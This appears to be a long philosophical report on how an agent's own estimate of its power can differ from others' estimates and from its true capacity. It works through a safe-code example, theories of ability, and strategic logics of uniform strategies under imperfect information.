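# First-person and third-person power: when an agent's view of its own capacity differs from the view others hold

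## What is power, and who judges how much of it an agent has?

An agent's power is, roughly, its ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The agent may be a person, a firm, an army or a computer program, so long as it acts on goals and beliefs. Philosophers have argued about power since Plato. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists now study it too, but there is still no agreed definition.

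Even with a better definition, power would be hard to judge because it is a capacity, and nobody observes a capacity directly. People infer what an agent could do from its past actions, equipment and title. The agent makes its own inferences, partly from evidence that nobody else has. These beliefs can conflict with each other and with the facts, but people still act on them. For example, a climber who overrates her ability may start up a wall she cannot finish, and a general may surrender a town he could have held because he overrates the enemy.

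### The ability to bring things about

Several well-known definitions tie power to what the agent wants. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the means at hand for getting some future good. Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as "the production of intended effects". In *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, the social psychologist Overbeck (2010) offers Russell's phrase as the broadest definition available.

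In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, the philosopher Gilabert defines an agent's power over an outcome as the degree to which the agent can settle, by will, whether that outcome happens. Requiring will excludes mere physical effects, such as the water a man displaces when he falls into a pond. The definition allows for degrees of power, since two players may both be able to win a game while one is more likely to. The outcome can concern anything, including a machine, another person, or the agent's own conduct, as when someone has the self-discipline to get up at five.

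Gilabert defines power with respect to one outcome at a time. Comparing two agents' overall power is harder. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proposes that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Decision theorists call such a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome, a lottery. Each strategy, a rule for what to do in every situation the agent may meet, produces one lottery. $L(A)$ is the set of lotteries produced by all the strategies open to an agent in position A. On the simplest comparison, position A gives at least as much power as position B when $L(B) \subseteq L(A)$, meaning that an agent in A could produce every lottery available in B.

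This comparison works well when one position lets an agent reach every outcome the other does. A living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it were dead, and it can also reach other outcomes. But a surgeon and a judge can each do things that the other cannot, so neither can reach every outcome the other can. Tarsney tries looser comparisons, including one that disregards which particular outcomes an agent can reach, but proves that no ranking of options by power can both order every pair and be one that agents with most goals would tend to follow.

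Tarsney deliberately leaves the agent's desires out of the measure of power, although in ordinary speech power often means the ability to get what one desires. The paper aims to predict the behavior of AI agents whose goals are unknown, so a measure that needed those goals would be useless there. A more general reason to leave desires out is to distinguish power from luck. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a paper on people who rely on an AI adviser, requires a measure of power to track the ability to change outcomes, however good the reachable outcomes already are. An heir whose trustees run the estate to his complete satisfaction, and would run it the same way whatever he said, is lucky but has very little power over it.

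### Power to do things and power over people

Much of political theory uses the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces a long division between "power-to", the capacity to act, and "power-over", getting other people to do what one wants. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In support of the "power-to" view, Hanna Pitkin pointed out that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able".

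In 1974 Steven Lukes objected that defining power as an ability obscures conflict, which is the reason people study power. By 2005 he had accepted that power is a potential that an agent may never use, and that power over others is one ability among many, the ability to impose one's will. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg disagree, and hold that ability and power over others are two different concepts covered by the same word.

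The broad definition matches Lukes's later view. It also matches *Interpersonal Power*, by the management scholars Sturm and Antonakis, which defines power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over "entities", a word chosen to cover people and everything else. This definition is more useful for comparing belief with fact, because people misjudge both power over people and power over things. The distinction between the two still matters, because a lock behaves the same way whatever anyone thinks of the person turning the key, whereas employees, voters and soldiers respond to what they believe about the person giving orders. Overbeck adds that social power belongs to relationships more than to individuals, since the same person may have a great deal of it in one setting and little in another. Estimating someone's power over others therefore partly means estimating how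 those others will respond.

### A tennis player without a racquet

Two people can disagree about what an agent can do without either being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a well-trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet. She has everything she needs to serve, and philosophers say that she has the specific ability to do so. A player with identical training who has no racquet and is miles from any court lacks that specific ability, but she still has the general ability because she is trained and has served many times before. If her coach says she can serve and her friend says she can't, the coach may mean her general ability and the friend her specific one.

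Control is different from opportunity. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, but only in the weak sense that agents are able to do whatever they actually do. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Philosophers disagree about how much control it requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the difference between the two abilities may be one of degree.

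### The safe with 1,000 codes

This report distinguishes four quantities. *Best-case capacity* is what an agent could bring about if it happened to choose the best actions open to it. *Effective capacity* is what it brings about when it acts on its actual beliefs and skills. *First-person power* is the capacity the agent believes it has, and *third-person power* is the capacity others attribute to it, rightly or wrongly.

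Suppose a woman has one try at opening a safe with a three-digit code. One of the 1,000 possible codes opens the safe, and nothing prevents her from typing it, so her best-case capacity to open the safe is 1. She is sure she remembers the code as 417, but that is the code to a locker she once rented and has no connection with the safe. She is guessing without knowing it, so her effective capacity is 1/1,000. She puts her chance of success at 0.95, which is her first-person power. A bystander who thinks she is a locksmith puts it at 0.9, which is her third-person power as he judges it.

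Small changes to the story affect these numbers independently. If she learns that the true code begins with an 8, and believes it, her effective capacity rises to 1/100 while her best-case capacity stays at 1. If a colleague hands her the correct code, the two are equal. If the bolt has rusted solid, both drop to 0, and information won't help. The gap between best-case and effective capacity is therefore the part of her chance of failure that better choices would remove. For the woman with the false memory, the gap is 0.999, and she needs only the correct three digits to close it.

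The safe example also shows that the definition of power by lotteries is ambiguous. Before she knows the code, she can leave the keypad alone and have no chance of opening the safe, or type something and have a chance of 0.001. Once she knows the code, she can reach any probability from 0 to 1. Tarsney therefore counts information as a source of power, or at least holds that free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries. But that result depends on using probabilities that reflect what the agent knows. Someone who calculated them from the actual code would say that she had the full range from the start and that learning the code added nothing.

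When people say what an agent can do, they seem to tend to mean its effective capacity. In an example from Schwarz's *Ability and Possibility*, Maisy wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, and it sounds false to say that she can open it. Still, one of the combinations she could enter would open it, and philosophers dispute whether an agent can have an ability that it doesn't know about.

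Researchers in other fields have made similar distinctions. The psychologist Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms for control and first separated objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. For artificial agents, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish the control an agent could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and the control it can actually exercise. They found no workable definition of this last kind, because it depends both on the agent's mistakes about the world and on preferences that rule out some of its options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) comes closer to effective capacity. Its measure essentially counts how many goals a person can freely choose to reach, given their information, their cognitive abilities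 and how others behave.

### How the estimates go wrong

The woman at the safe and the bystander both overrate her power to open it. In another version of the story, a retired clerk may be convinced that she has forgotten the code, though she would still type it correctly from habit nine times in ten. In a third, the owner of the safe may arrive in gardening clothes, and onlookers may take her for a stranger guessing at the code.

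| Situation | Effective capacity | First-person power | Third-person power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She overrates herself: false memory, and a bystander who knows it is false | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| She underrates herself: the retired clerk, watched by an old colleague | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Observers misjudge her: the owner in gardening clothes | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Both err in the same direction: false memory, and a bystander who takes her for a locksmith | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

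The two estimates in the last row differ by only 0.05, but both are wrong by about 0.9. The owner and her observer differ by 0.999, even though the owner is exactly right. The size of the disagreement between an agent and an observer is therefore a poor guide to how wrong either of them is. Agreement is reassuring only if their evidence is independent and reasonably good.

Onlookers often judge an agent's control no more accurately than the agent does. In *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, Jenkins and Ward report three experiments in which people judged how much control a choice gave over what happened next. Each problem had 60 trials, and on each trial a choice between two responses was followed by one of two outcomes. Some participants made the choices and others only watched. In every condition, their judgments rose with the number of successful trials and had no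 relation to the real degree of control. With enough successes, people saw control even where the same result would have come anyway. The task is artificial, but the results are evidence against the idea that an onlooker automatically corrects for an agent's illusions, because both relied on the number of successes.

Whether the woman with the false memory overrates herself also depends on the benchmark. She overrates herself by 0.949 relative to her effective capacity but slightly underrates herself relative to her best-case capacity of 1. A psychologist studying overconfidence would use effective capacity, since the woman's 0.95 is a prediction about what will happen when she types the number she has in mind. An engineer checking whether anyone could get past the lock would use the best case.

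The bystander's 0.9 also has problems. He is wrong about her trade, and even if she were a locksmith, he might be right about her general ability to open safes but wrong about this one, if she had left her tools at home and had only one guess at the keypad.

### Two meanings of "from outside"

People who write about power often contrast how it looks to the agent with how it looks from outside. "From outside" can mean either what observers believe or what is true, and much of the confusion in discussions of power comes from switching between these meanings. The bystander believes the woman has a 0.9 chance of opening the safe, but her actual chance is one in a thousand. Only the bystander's estimate is third-person power. Her actual chance is her effective capacity, which would be the same if no one were watching.

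Observers are sometimes better placed than the agent to judge the agent's power, which makes it easy to equate their view with the truth, but they make characteristic errors too. Overbeck reports that observers tend to see power holders as unconstrained, and suggests, more tentatively, that power holders may see themselves as tightly constrained by other people's expectations or their own shortcomings. Suppose a manager thinks she can change very little, while her staff think she could change anything. An analyst who took the staff's view as the truth would conclude that she suffers from false modesty, but the staff may just as easily not know what her contract, budget and boss prevent her from doing. To find out who is right, someone has to establish what would happen if she tried to make a change.

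In technical work, the outside view usually means the agent's true power. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to one formal measure of control, distinguishes the agent's own estimate of its control, which a poor model of the world can skew, from the actual value, which depends on the agent's body and surroundings. Wilson and colleagues note that researchers know the true effects of an agent's actions in small simulated environments but typically not in large, complex ones. Where researchers don't know those effects, their figure for the agent's power is also an observer's estimate, which may be much better than a bystander's but can still be wrong.

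Even a fully informed observer has to decide which facts to hold fixed. The figure of 1/1,000 is a success rate across many people like this woman, each remembering a number unrelated to the code of the safe in front of them. Suppose the employee who set the code to 862 is standing behind her and hears her muttering 417. He knows she is about to fail and puts her chance at 0, because he holds both the code and her memory fixed. Neither he nor the person who said 1/1,000 is mistaken. Her best-case capacity of 1 comes from holding the code fixed and letting her type anything.

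## Can an agent have a power it does not know about?

An agent can be ignorant of its own power either because it doesn't realize it would succeed if it tried or because it doesn't know which act would bring success. The retired clerk thinks she has forgotten the code to the safe but would usually type it correctly. The woman who misremembers a locker code could type the right three digits but doesn't know what they are. Most theories of ability count the clerk as able to open the safe. The dispute is mainly about the woman, and it depends on whether a power has to be something the agent can use on purpose.

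### Abilities that people discover

The case for unknown powers compares abilities to properties like fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and it is fragile before anyone tests it. Abilities are similar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, since a person can have the ability to raise her arm while keeping it at her side. If an ability consists in what would happen under certain conditions, it can exist without anyone knowing about it. Some beliefs change the capacity they are about, but the clerk's doubts don't change what her fingers would do.

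The way people learn what they can do fits the idea that an agent can have a power it doesn't know about. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz imagines a robot that sends signals to its limbs at random and observes the results. When its arm goes up, the robot learns that it was able to raise the arm on that occasion. After many trials, it can infer that it could raise the arm now even if it doesn't. People reason in much the same way. Someone who has lifted weights both lighter and heavier than 18 kilograms can be confident of lifting 18, and someone who sees similar people lift 20 can expect to manage it too. But the evidence doesn't create the ability, since the lifter could have picked up the 18-kilogram weight before she ever thought about it.

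An agent's first-person power can be a reasonable estimate and still be far from the truth. Suppose a patient wakes from surgery unsure whether she can raise her arms. A door knob looks just as easy to grab whether or not the operation worked, and Schwarz argues that she can't tell from her inner sense of her body either. Until she tries to raise her arms, she has to rely on what she knew beforehand, such as how often the operation succeeds.

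People also use abilities without noticing. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, describes a cyclist who almost loses her balance on a wet road and makes several movements that prevent a fall. She has no time to choose or intend these movements. She probably couldn't list them afterwards, and might deny that she could perform some of them if a friend described them to her.

Powers over other people can go unnoticed too. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, discusses a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and attracts a thief. The man helped cause the robbery, but he didn't exercise power, because he didn't want to be robbed. Abizadeh nevertheless grants that, with muggers around, the man had the power to get himself mugged, though he presumably didn't know it. An undercover police officer could use that same power to catch the thief.

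### What use is it?

A power like the almsgiver's is useless to someone who doesn't know about it. Vetter points out that knowledge of our own abilities is crucial to planning. A woman who can ride a bicycle but is sure she can't will walk to the office, just as she would if she had never learned. Her ability is irrelevant to predicting her route, but it matters for predicting what she would do after a friend corrected her. The two sides of this debate are therefore often answering different practical questions.

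In *The Power of Knowledge*, Târziu (2025) compares Sylvie, who grew up in Paris, with Irma, a tourist who arrives on a surprise trip. Irma has heard of the Louvre but doesn't know where it is or how to reach it from her hotel. Târziu describes her as completely powerless in this setting, although she is as physically able to walk there as Sylvie is. This makes sense if power is the degree to which someone manages to impose her will on the world, because most of the walks Irma could take from her hotel do not end at the Louvre.

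But "completely" is too strong, even on Târziu's own account. Târziu treats knowledge as a resource, like a basket of apples. The apples make it possible to bake a pie, though their owner may be unable or unwilling to bake one. Knowledge likewise raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it, and someone who lacks it may still succeed through luck or a belief that happens to be true. Irma might follow a crowd and end up at the museum, so her ignorance reduces her effective capacity to reach it without eliminating it.

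More knowledge doesn't always make people feel more powerful, either. Târziu knows why the climate is changing and what could in principle stop it, but feels powerless to do anything about it. The paper separates this "subjective sense of power" from its objective measure. So a person's first-person power can fall when she learns something that leaves her effective capacity unchanged or even raises it.

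### Would she succeed if she tried?

According to the best-known theory of ability, the *conditional analysis*, an agent S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, and G. E. Moore made it influential in the early twentieth century. Both wanted to show that people can be free to act otherwise even if the past and the laws of nature settle everything they do. The condition includes nothing about the agent's beliefs, so on this theory an agent can have a power she does not know about. The clerk would probably open the safe if she tried, so she can probably open it, whatever she thinks.

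The word "probably" raises a problem for the conditional analysis. Suppose a good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses. The analysis implies that she was unable to make it, which sounds wrong. Defenders can reply that she lacked the specific ability on that occasion but still had the general one. Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) instead holds that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The sufficient proportion depends on the context. The clerk's success rate of nine in ten would be enough for someone who wants his passport out of the safe, but perhaps not for a bank hiring a clerk.

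Other counterexamples involve people who can't try. Keith Lehrer imagined someone offered a bowl of candy who has a pathological aversion to the red sugar balls in it, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to. A comatose patient, likewise, would move her arm if she tried, but she can't try. The conditional is true in both cases, but neither person has the ability.

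A belief might have the same effect. If the clerk is so certain she has forgotten the code that she can't bring herself to try, her belief disables her much as a coma would. More often, such a belief just makes trying seem pointless. Schwarz thinks that even a person with a phobia of spiders can decide to touch one but would much rather not. If a hundred dollars would persuade the clerk to put her hand on the keypad, her belief was only discouraging her, and she was able to open the safe all along.

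### The right act under the wrong name

The woman with the false memory is a harder case, because she is willing to try. If she tries to open the safe, she types 417 and nothing happens, so on the conditional analysis she can't open it. But if she tried to type 862, the actual code, the safe would open, so the result depends on whether the analysis is applied to trying to open the safe or trying to type 862.

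The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2017 revision by Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues that uses the more generous attempt. On their view, an agent is able to do A if there is some "practically available" action such that, if she tries to do it, she does A. Typing 862 is presumably available to the woman, so she can open the safe. The original analysis therefore matches her effective capacity, and the revision matches her best-case capacity. But Mandelkern and colleagues don't explain what makes an action practically available. That notion already sounds like a kind of ability, and Lehrer's candy example shows that it needs explaining.

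Jaster discusses people whose mistake is only about a name. Klaus can easily play a chord that he thinks of as "the cool chord". It is C minor, but Klaus thinks "C minor" is the name for D minor, so he plays the wrong chord whenever he sets out to play C minor. Ela can cycle from Warsaw to Wrocław, whose German name is Breslau, but she thinks "Breslau" is the German word for Belgium. If she sets off for Breslau, she'll head for Belgium or give up on the way.

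Jaster argues that both of them have the ability anyway. When Klaus intends to play the cool chord, he intends to play a chord that is in fact C minor, and he succeeds. Philosophers call this an intention *de re*, or about the thing itself. Klaus is in full control of his fingers throughout, but he lacks a reliable link between playing C minor and the intention *de dicto*, the one he would express with the words "C minor".

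This seems right about Klaus, but the same reasoning appears to cover the woman at the safe. She could intend to type 862, and typing 862 would be opening the safe. One possible reply is that Klaus has a skill, while she would only be making a lucky guess. If musicians renamed the chord tomorrow, Klaus's fingers would still produce the same notes, but if the owner reset the code, typing 862 would achieve nothing and the woman wouldn't know what to type instead. In Jaster's terms, whether she can open the safe depends on whether the code is 862 in all the relevant possible situations. If it is, she could form an intention that would open the safe every time. If the code varies, no intention she could form would succeed more than one time in a thousand.

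Abizadeh describes a case in which an agent exercises his power only after learning how his situation works. A household god has arranged things so that whenever Master tries to treat Slave badly, he treats her well, and vice versa. At first Master never gets what he wants, and so he never exercises his power. Then he discovers the arrangement, starts to aim for the opposite of what he prefers, and gets his way every time. Abizadeh counts this as an exercise of power, although Master never directly intends the result he gets.

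Only Master's knowledge has changed. Both treatments were available to him from the start, so his best-case capacity was always complete. But Abizadeh's test for having a power is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favored it. Before his discovery, the outcome Master favored was the one that wouldn't come about, so by this test he gained a power when he learned how his actions turned out. By the same test, the clerk has a power she doesn't know about, since she would get the safe open if she wanted to, but the woman with the false memory does not have one.

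Abizadeh accepts that an agent can have power without foresight. A prime minister may be unable to predict any consequences of her decisions, and may act from habit or a sense of duty to procedure, but Abizadeh thinks it absurd to infer that her office gives her no power. Her decisions still determine what happens to a great many people, though she can't steer toward an outcome chosen in advance. An opponent who fears what she might do and an ally who hopes she will keep a promise could therefore reasonably disagree about how powerful she is.

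### Luck, dice and elevators

Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability describes part of this disagreement. Anyone who happens to type 862 has the simple ability to do so but lacks the control that intentional ability requires, as does someone who rolls a six with a fair die. Most people who deny that the woman can open the safe probably mean intentional ability, and those who insist that she can mean simple ability.

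Schwarz argues that the word "can" is ambiguous in this way. Accidental success is enough for the weaker sort of ability, which Schwarz calls "effective", but not for the stronger sort, which Schwarz calls "transparent". Despite the similar names, Schwarz's effective ability is closer to best-case capacity than to effective capacity, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows.

In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz applies the weaker reading to an elevator that manages a load of 5,000 kilograms only when the temperature is between 0 and 1 degree Celsius. He thinks the elevator can carry that load, though someone may have to cool the air first. The stronger reading doesn't apply, because an elevator knows nothing. The woman can open the safe in the same weaker sense, though she has to enter 862 first. This sense is often all anyone wants to know about an elevator, since an engineer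 can read the manual and adjust the temperature. It's less helpful to be told that a person can open a safe when neither she nor anyone nearby knows the code.

The phrase "by luck" can hide a difference between the die and the safe. Someone who has the code could turn the woman's simple ability into an intentional one by telling her three digits, but no instruction would enable a player to get a six on an ordinary roll of a fair die. If no choice of throw improves the odds, the player's best-case and effective capacities are both one in six. The woman at the safe therefore arguably has a hidden power to discover, while the player does not. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money on information.

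The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mandelkern has recently objected to positing a separate sense of ability that requires control. If he is right, ability has only one sense, and in that sense the woman can open the safe. People who resist saying so would then be reacting to something else, such as how unhelpful the statement would be.

### Remote powers

If every act that would work counts, people may turn out to have some very remote powers. On the analysis in Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger for Chief Justice in 1970. Similarly, a twelve-year-old boy might have the power to hit the first home run of a baseball season many years away. Goldman reports in *Power, time, and cost* that David Braybrooke objected to this result. Braybrooke thought that Nixon and the boy might be able to acquire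 these powers but didn't have them yet.

Nixon's case is awkward for anyone who ties power to the best available acts, because there was a route from his life in 1940 to the nomination, and he took it. Distance in time is at most part of the problem. A woman who signs a will today can have power over who owns her house in thirty years, because she knows what to do and can do it now. In 1940, neither Nixon nor anyone else could have identified the steps that would lead to the nomination, and many of those steps depended on other people.

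Peter Morriss's distinction between *ability* and *ableness* deals with part of the difficulty. Much like specific ability, ableness requires both ability and the opportunity to act. Opportunities may be scarce, so people who all have the ability sometimes have to compete for ableness. For example, in 1940 Nixon may have had the talents of a president, but he had no opportunity to nominate a judge.

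The distinction between ability and opportunity is less helpful with ignorance, because it doesn't by itself determine where knowledge belongs. The woman at the safe has working fingers and a working keypad in front of her, so she has both the ability and the opportunity to type 862. She lacks only the knowledge that 862 is the code. One could treat that knowledge as part of her ability, like a pianist's training, or as part of her opportunity, like the presence of a piano. One could also leave it out of both and say that she is able to open the safe.

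### Knowing how, and knowing that one can

Having an ability may seem to require at least knowing how to use it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle and his followers went further and held that knowing how to do something is the same as having the ability to do it. *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012) defends a qualified version of this view, mainly by considering what happens when people learn to do things. By contrast, "intellectualists" such as Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. In their view, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim.

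The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two weaker claims, one of which is that know-how implies ability. A retired ski instructor who can no longer physically get down a slope seems to be a counterexample, since she may still know how to ski and be able to teach it. Defenders of the claim reply that she keeps the ability in one sense, because she would succeed in suitable circumstances, such as with a healthy body. Others think "knows how" has two readings, only one of which implies ability.

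The other claim, that ability implies know-how, bears more directly on unknown powers. If it is true, the woman with the false memory can't open the safe, because she doesn't know how. But the claim wouldn't rule out the clerk's power, because she may know how to open the safe, in the sense that her fingers reliably follow the right pattern, without knowing *that* she can. The ski instructor could make the opposite mistake. In her first winter back in the mountains, she might think she can ski because she knows how, and discover that she can't only when she tries.

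The clerk is more puzzling for an intellectualist. If know-how is knowledge of a fact, it's hard to see which fact she knows, since she would sincerely deny knowing the code. An intellectualist could reply that she knows that this pattern of movements opens the safe, even though she can't put it into words. That reply may work, but it makes the knowledge so hard to recognize that she could have it and still believe she can't open the safe.

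### What should someone do when unsure what she can do?

One of the better arguments against unknown powers comes from a puzzle about the word "ought". People often judge what someone ought to do by the information available to her. A physician ought to examine her patient, even if starting the best treatment immediately would have been better. By this standard, two people with the same evidence ought to do the same thing. But "ought" also seems to imply "can". If Jones is lost in the woods and his phone is dead, it is absurd to say that he ought to look at the map on his phone.

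Schwarz shows that these two principles conflict with ordinary ignorance. If Jones's evidence settles what he ought to do, and he can do whatever he ought to do, then his evidence must also settle that he can do it. But people often have incomplete or misleading evidence about their own abilities, and Jones, for example, may not know that his phone is dead.

The problem extends to better options that the agent doesn't know about. A chess player can hardly be obliged to move her bishop if moving her rook would be better, so her evidence would have to settle that she has no better move. Suppose the clerk's employer needs the safe open, and the clerk calls a locksmith because she thinks she has forgotten the code. Given what she believes, that was the right thing to do, though she could very probably have opened the safe herself and saved the fee. Counting her unknown ability as one of her options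 would make a sensible decision look like a mistake.

Schwarz develops the answer with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but Jill can't find out which. She ought to give drug A. Now suppose that drug B is the cure, and that someone has secretly thrown drug A away and put drug C in its package. Jill thinks she can give drug A, but she can't. Schwarz says she ought to give the drug in drug A's package, because that is the right choice given her evidence, although it will kill her patient.

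Redescribing the act in this way helps preserve the link between "ought" and "can", but Jill's evidence doesn't strictly rule out that the package is empty or that a seizure will stop her from opening it. Schwarz therefore concludes that the options in such judgments are acts of trying or deciding, which he calls "willings". In everyday talk, people ignore the possibility of a seizure and say that Jill ought to give the drug.

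Jill's case also shows why knowing that one can do something isn't always enough. She knows that she can cure her patient, since one of drugs B and C would do it. But "cure the patient" can't be one of the options she chooses between, or it would obviously be the best. An option in a decision has to be described in a way that lets her pick it out. The same holds for a woman who knows that one of the 1,000 codes will open the safe. She can decide to type 862 or 417, but she can't decide to type the right code, because she doesn't know which it is.

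Schwarz admits that willings look strange, since nobody seems to have infallible knowledge of any real event in their own head. He compares them to the basic commands in a robot's control system. The robot assumes that it can issue command 2 and uses experience to estimate what will follow. The command usually raises its arm, but if a wall is in the way, the arm presses against the wall. Doubting whether it can issue the command would be of little use to the robot, because it would then have to decide whether to *try* to issue it, and the same doubt could arise again. Schwarz thinks that humans probably work roughly this way, and that willings are a useful fiction.

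If this is right, an agent knows all of its options. But people who ask how powerful an agent is almost always want to know what its basic commands would lead to, not just what the commands are, and the agent can be wrong about what they would lead to. The argument gives good reason to leave unknown powers out of a judgment about what someone should have done, but it doesn't show that the person lacked those powers.

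### Power as it looks to the person deciding

Some political theorists take the decision-maker's position as the starting point for understanding power in general. They argue that rival notions of power, such as power to act and power over people, or ability and influence, fit together when viewed from the position of an agent deciding how to use power. The most illuminating agent to consider is one who wants to use power responsibly. For example, a teacher deciding how to behave in front of her students has reason to consider both her official authority and the influence she has because students copy her. An outside observer who looked only for orders and obedience might miss that influence.

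This approach fits well with Schwarz's conclusion about options, and it explains why people care about power. But it works badly when the person deciding is mistaken. The clerk would leave her best method for opening the safe off her list, and the woman with the false memory would include a method that doesn't work. An analysis that treated either list as an account of what the woman could do would define power as first-person power, so neither woman could be wrong about what she could do.

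It has even more trouble with power that works without any decision. Abizadeh describes a prophet whose admirers serve her every wish before she is conscious of having it. He also argues that men in patriarchal societies can often get what they prefer without any intentional action, because others have learned to defer to them. A man in this position may believe that he is just good at persuading people. He never deliberates about using his power, because others defer before he has to decide. Abizadeh calls this "elicitory" power, and follows Morriss in distinguishing such passive power from active power.

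Keith Dowding rejects this description. He says that people who passively benefit from social structures have "systematic luck", not power. This is partly right, since the heir whose trustees ignore his wishes is only lucky. But if the prophet came to want something else, her admirers would provide that instead. Under Abizadeh's test, which is whether an outcome would come about if the agent favored it, the prophet is powerful and the heir is lucky, whether or not either of them has noticed how they get what they want.

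A defender of the decision-maker's viewpoint could reply that a conscientious person would look for influence she hasn't noticed. She would ask her colleagues whether they agree with her or merely defer to her, and she would take their answers seriously. That is good advice, but she can discover the influence this way only if she had it before she asked.

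## What is the difference between having a winning strategy and knowing one?

One of the 1,000 codes would open the safe for the woman with the false memory, but she doesn't know which. Logicians who study strategic ability distinguish the claim that some strategy would succeed from the stronger claim that there is a particular strategy the agent knows would succeed.

### What agents can enforce

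*Alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, is a formal language for stating what agents can make happen. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed it, and computer scientists now use it to check designs such as electronic voting systems. A model in this logic has a set of states, a list of the actions open to each agent in each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the agents' combined actions. The formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle \varphi$ means that the agents in group $A$ have a strategy that brings about $\varphi$ whatever the other agents do. The goal $\varphi$ can concern the next moment, some later moment or all later moments.

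In the original version, every agent sees the whole state. The version for incomplete information also records which states each agent cannot tell apart. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) gives the example of a voter and a coercer. The voter picks one of two candidates. On her way out, she can give the coercer proof of her vote, such as a photograph of the ballot, or refuse. He then decides whether to punish her. If she refuses, he can't tell how she voted.

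An agent with incomplete information needs a *uniform* strategy, which prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. In symbols, $\sigma(s) = \sigma(s')$ whenever $s \sim s'$, where $\sigma$ is the strategy and $\sim$ means "looks the same to the agent". Maubert, Pinchinat and Bozzelli explain in *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies* (2013) that other strategies aren't "playable", because nobody can plan to act differently in situations she can't distinguish. In these models, an agent also has the same options in both situations, because she could otherwise use the difference to tell them apart.

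The coercer can still ensure that the voter either votes for his candidate or is punished, by punishing everyone who doesn't show him proof of the right vote. This strategy is uniform because he treats everyone who withholds proof alike. But he can't ensure that he punishes only the disobedient, since an obedient voter who keeps her photograph to herself looks the same to him as a disobedient voter who shows him nothing.

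### The two-code safe

Now take a safe with a one-digit code. The woman knows that the code is 7 or 8, but not which, and she has one try. The two situations look the same to her, so her only sensible uniform strategies are to press 7 and to press 8.

Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) describe two standard notions of ability for such cases in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to the ThreeBallot*. An agent has *objective ability* if some uniform strategy succeeds from the real situation, and *subjective ability* if some uniform strategy succeeds from every situation she considers possible. The woman has the objective ability to open the safe, because pressing 7 works if the code is 7 and pressing 8 works if the code is 8. But she doesn't have the subjective ability, because neither press works in both situations.

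She does know that a winning press exists, because in every situation she considers possible, some press wins ($\forall s\, \exists \sigma$). To know *which* press wins, she would need a single press that wins in all of those situations ($\exists \sigma\, \forall s$). The physician Jill was in the same position with drugs B and C.

Objective ability depends on when the code becomes fixed. Suppose the lock sets its own code to 7 or 8, out of sight, a second after the woman walks in. Until then, she has no objective ability to open the safe, because whichever digit she plans to press, the code may be set to the other. Once the code is set, she has the ability, although she has learned nothing and done nothing. Maubert and colleagues use this effect to express subjective ability in terms of objective ability. They add an artificial starting point from which an opponent can move to any of the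 situations that the player can't tell apart. Objective ability at the new starting point is then equivalent to subjective ability at the old one. The two notions therefore differ in whether they treat the unknown code as already settled or as a move still to come.

Best-case capacity is a looser standard than either notion, because it lets the woman press whatever digit the lock has set. Jamroga and colleagues describe it as what agents might be able to do "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way". A program can check it in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, whereas checking subjective ability is much harder. They therefore use best-case capacity as an upper bound. If even lucky guesses wouldn't achieve the goal, neither will any strategy the agent could knowingly follow.

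### Reading the note first

Suppose the woman knows that someone has left a note with the correct code beside the keypad. She can now follow a longer strategy of reading the note and then pressing 7 or 8, whichever is written on it. This strategy is uniform because the two situations no longer look the same to her once she has read the note. It also succeeds from both of the situations she considers possible at the start. She therefore has the subjective ability to open the safe even before she reads the note, though she still can't knowingly open it with her next action. An agent can know a strategy without knowing in advance which acts it will involve, if she knows how to find out.

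She also has to remember what she read. Belardinelli and colleagues let a strategy depend only on the current state, so anything the agent remembers has to be part of that state. If the woman forgets the digit before she reaches the keypad, the two situations look the same to her again and she loses her subjective ability.

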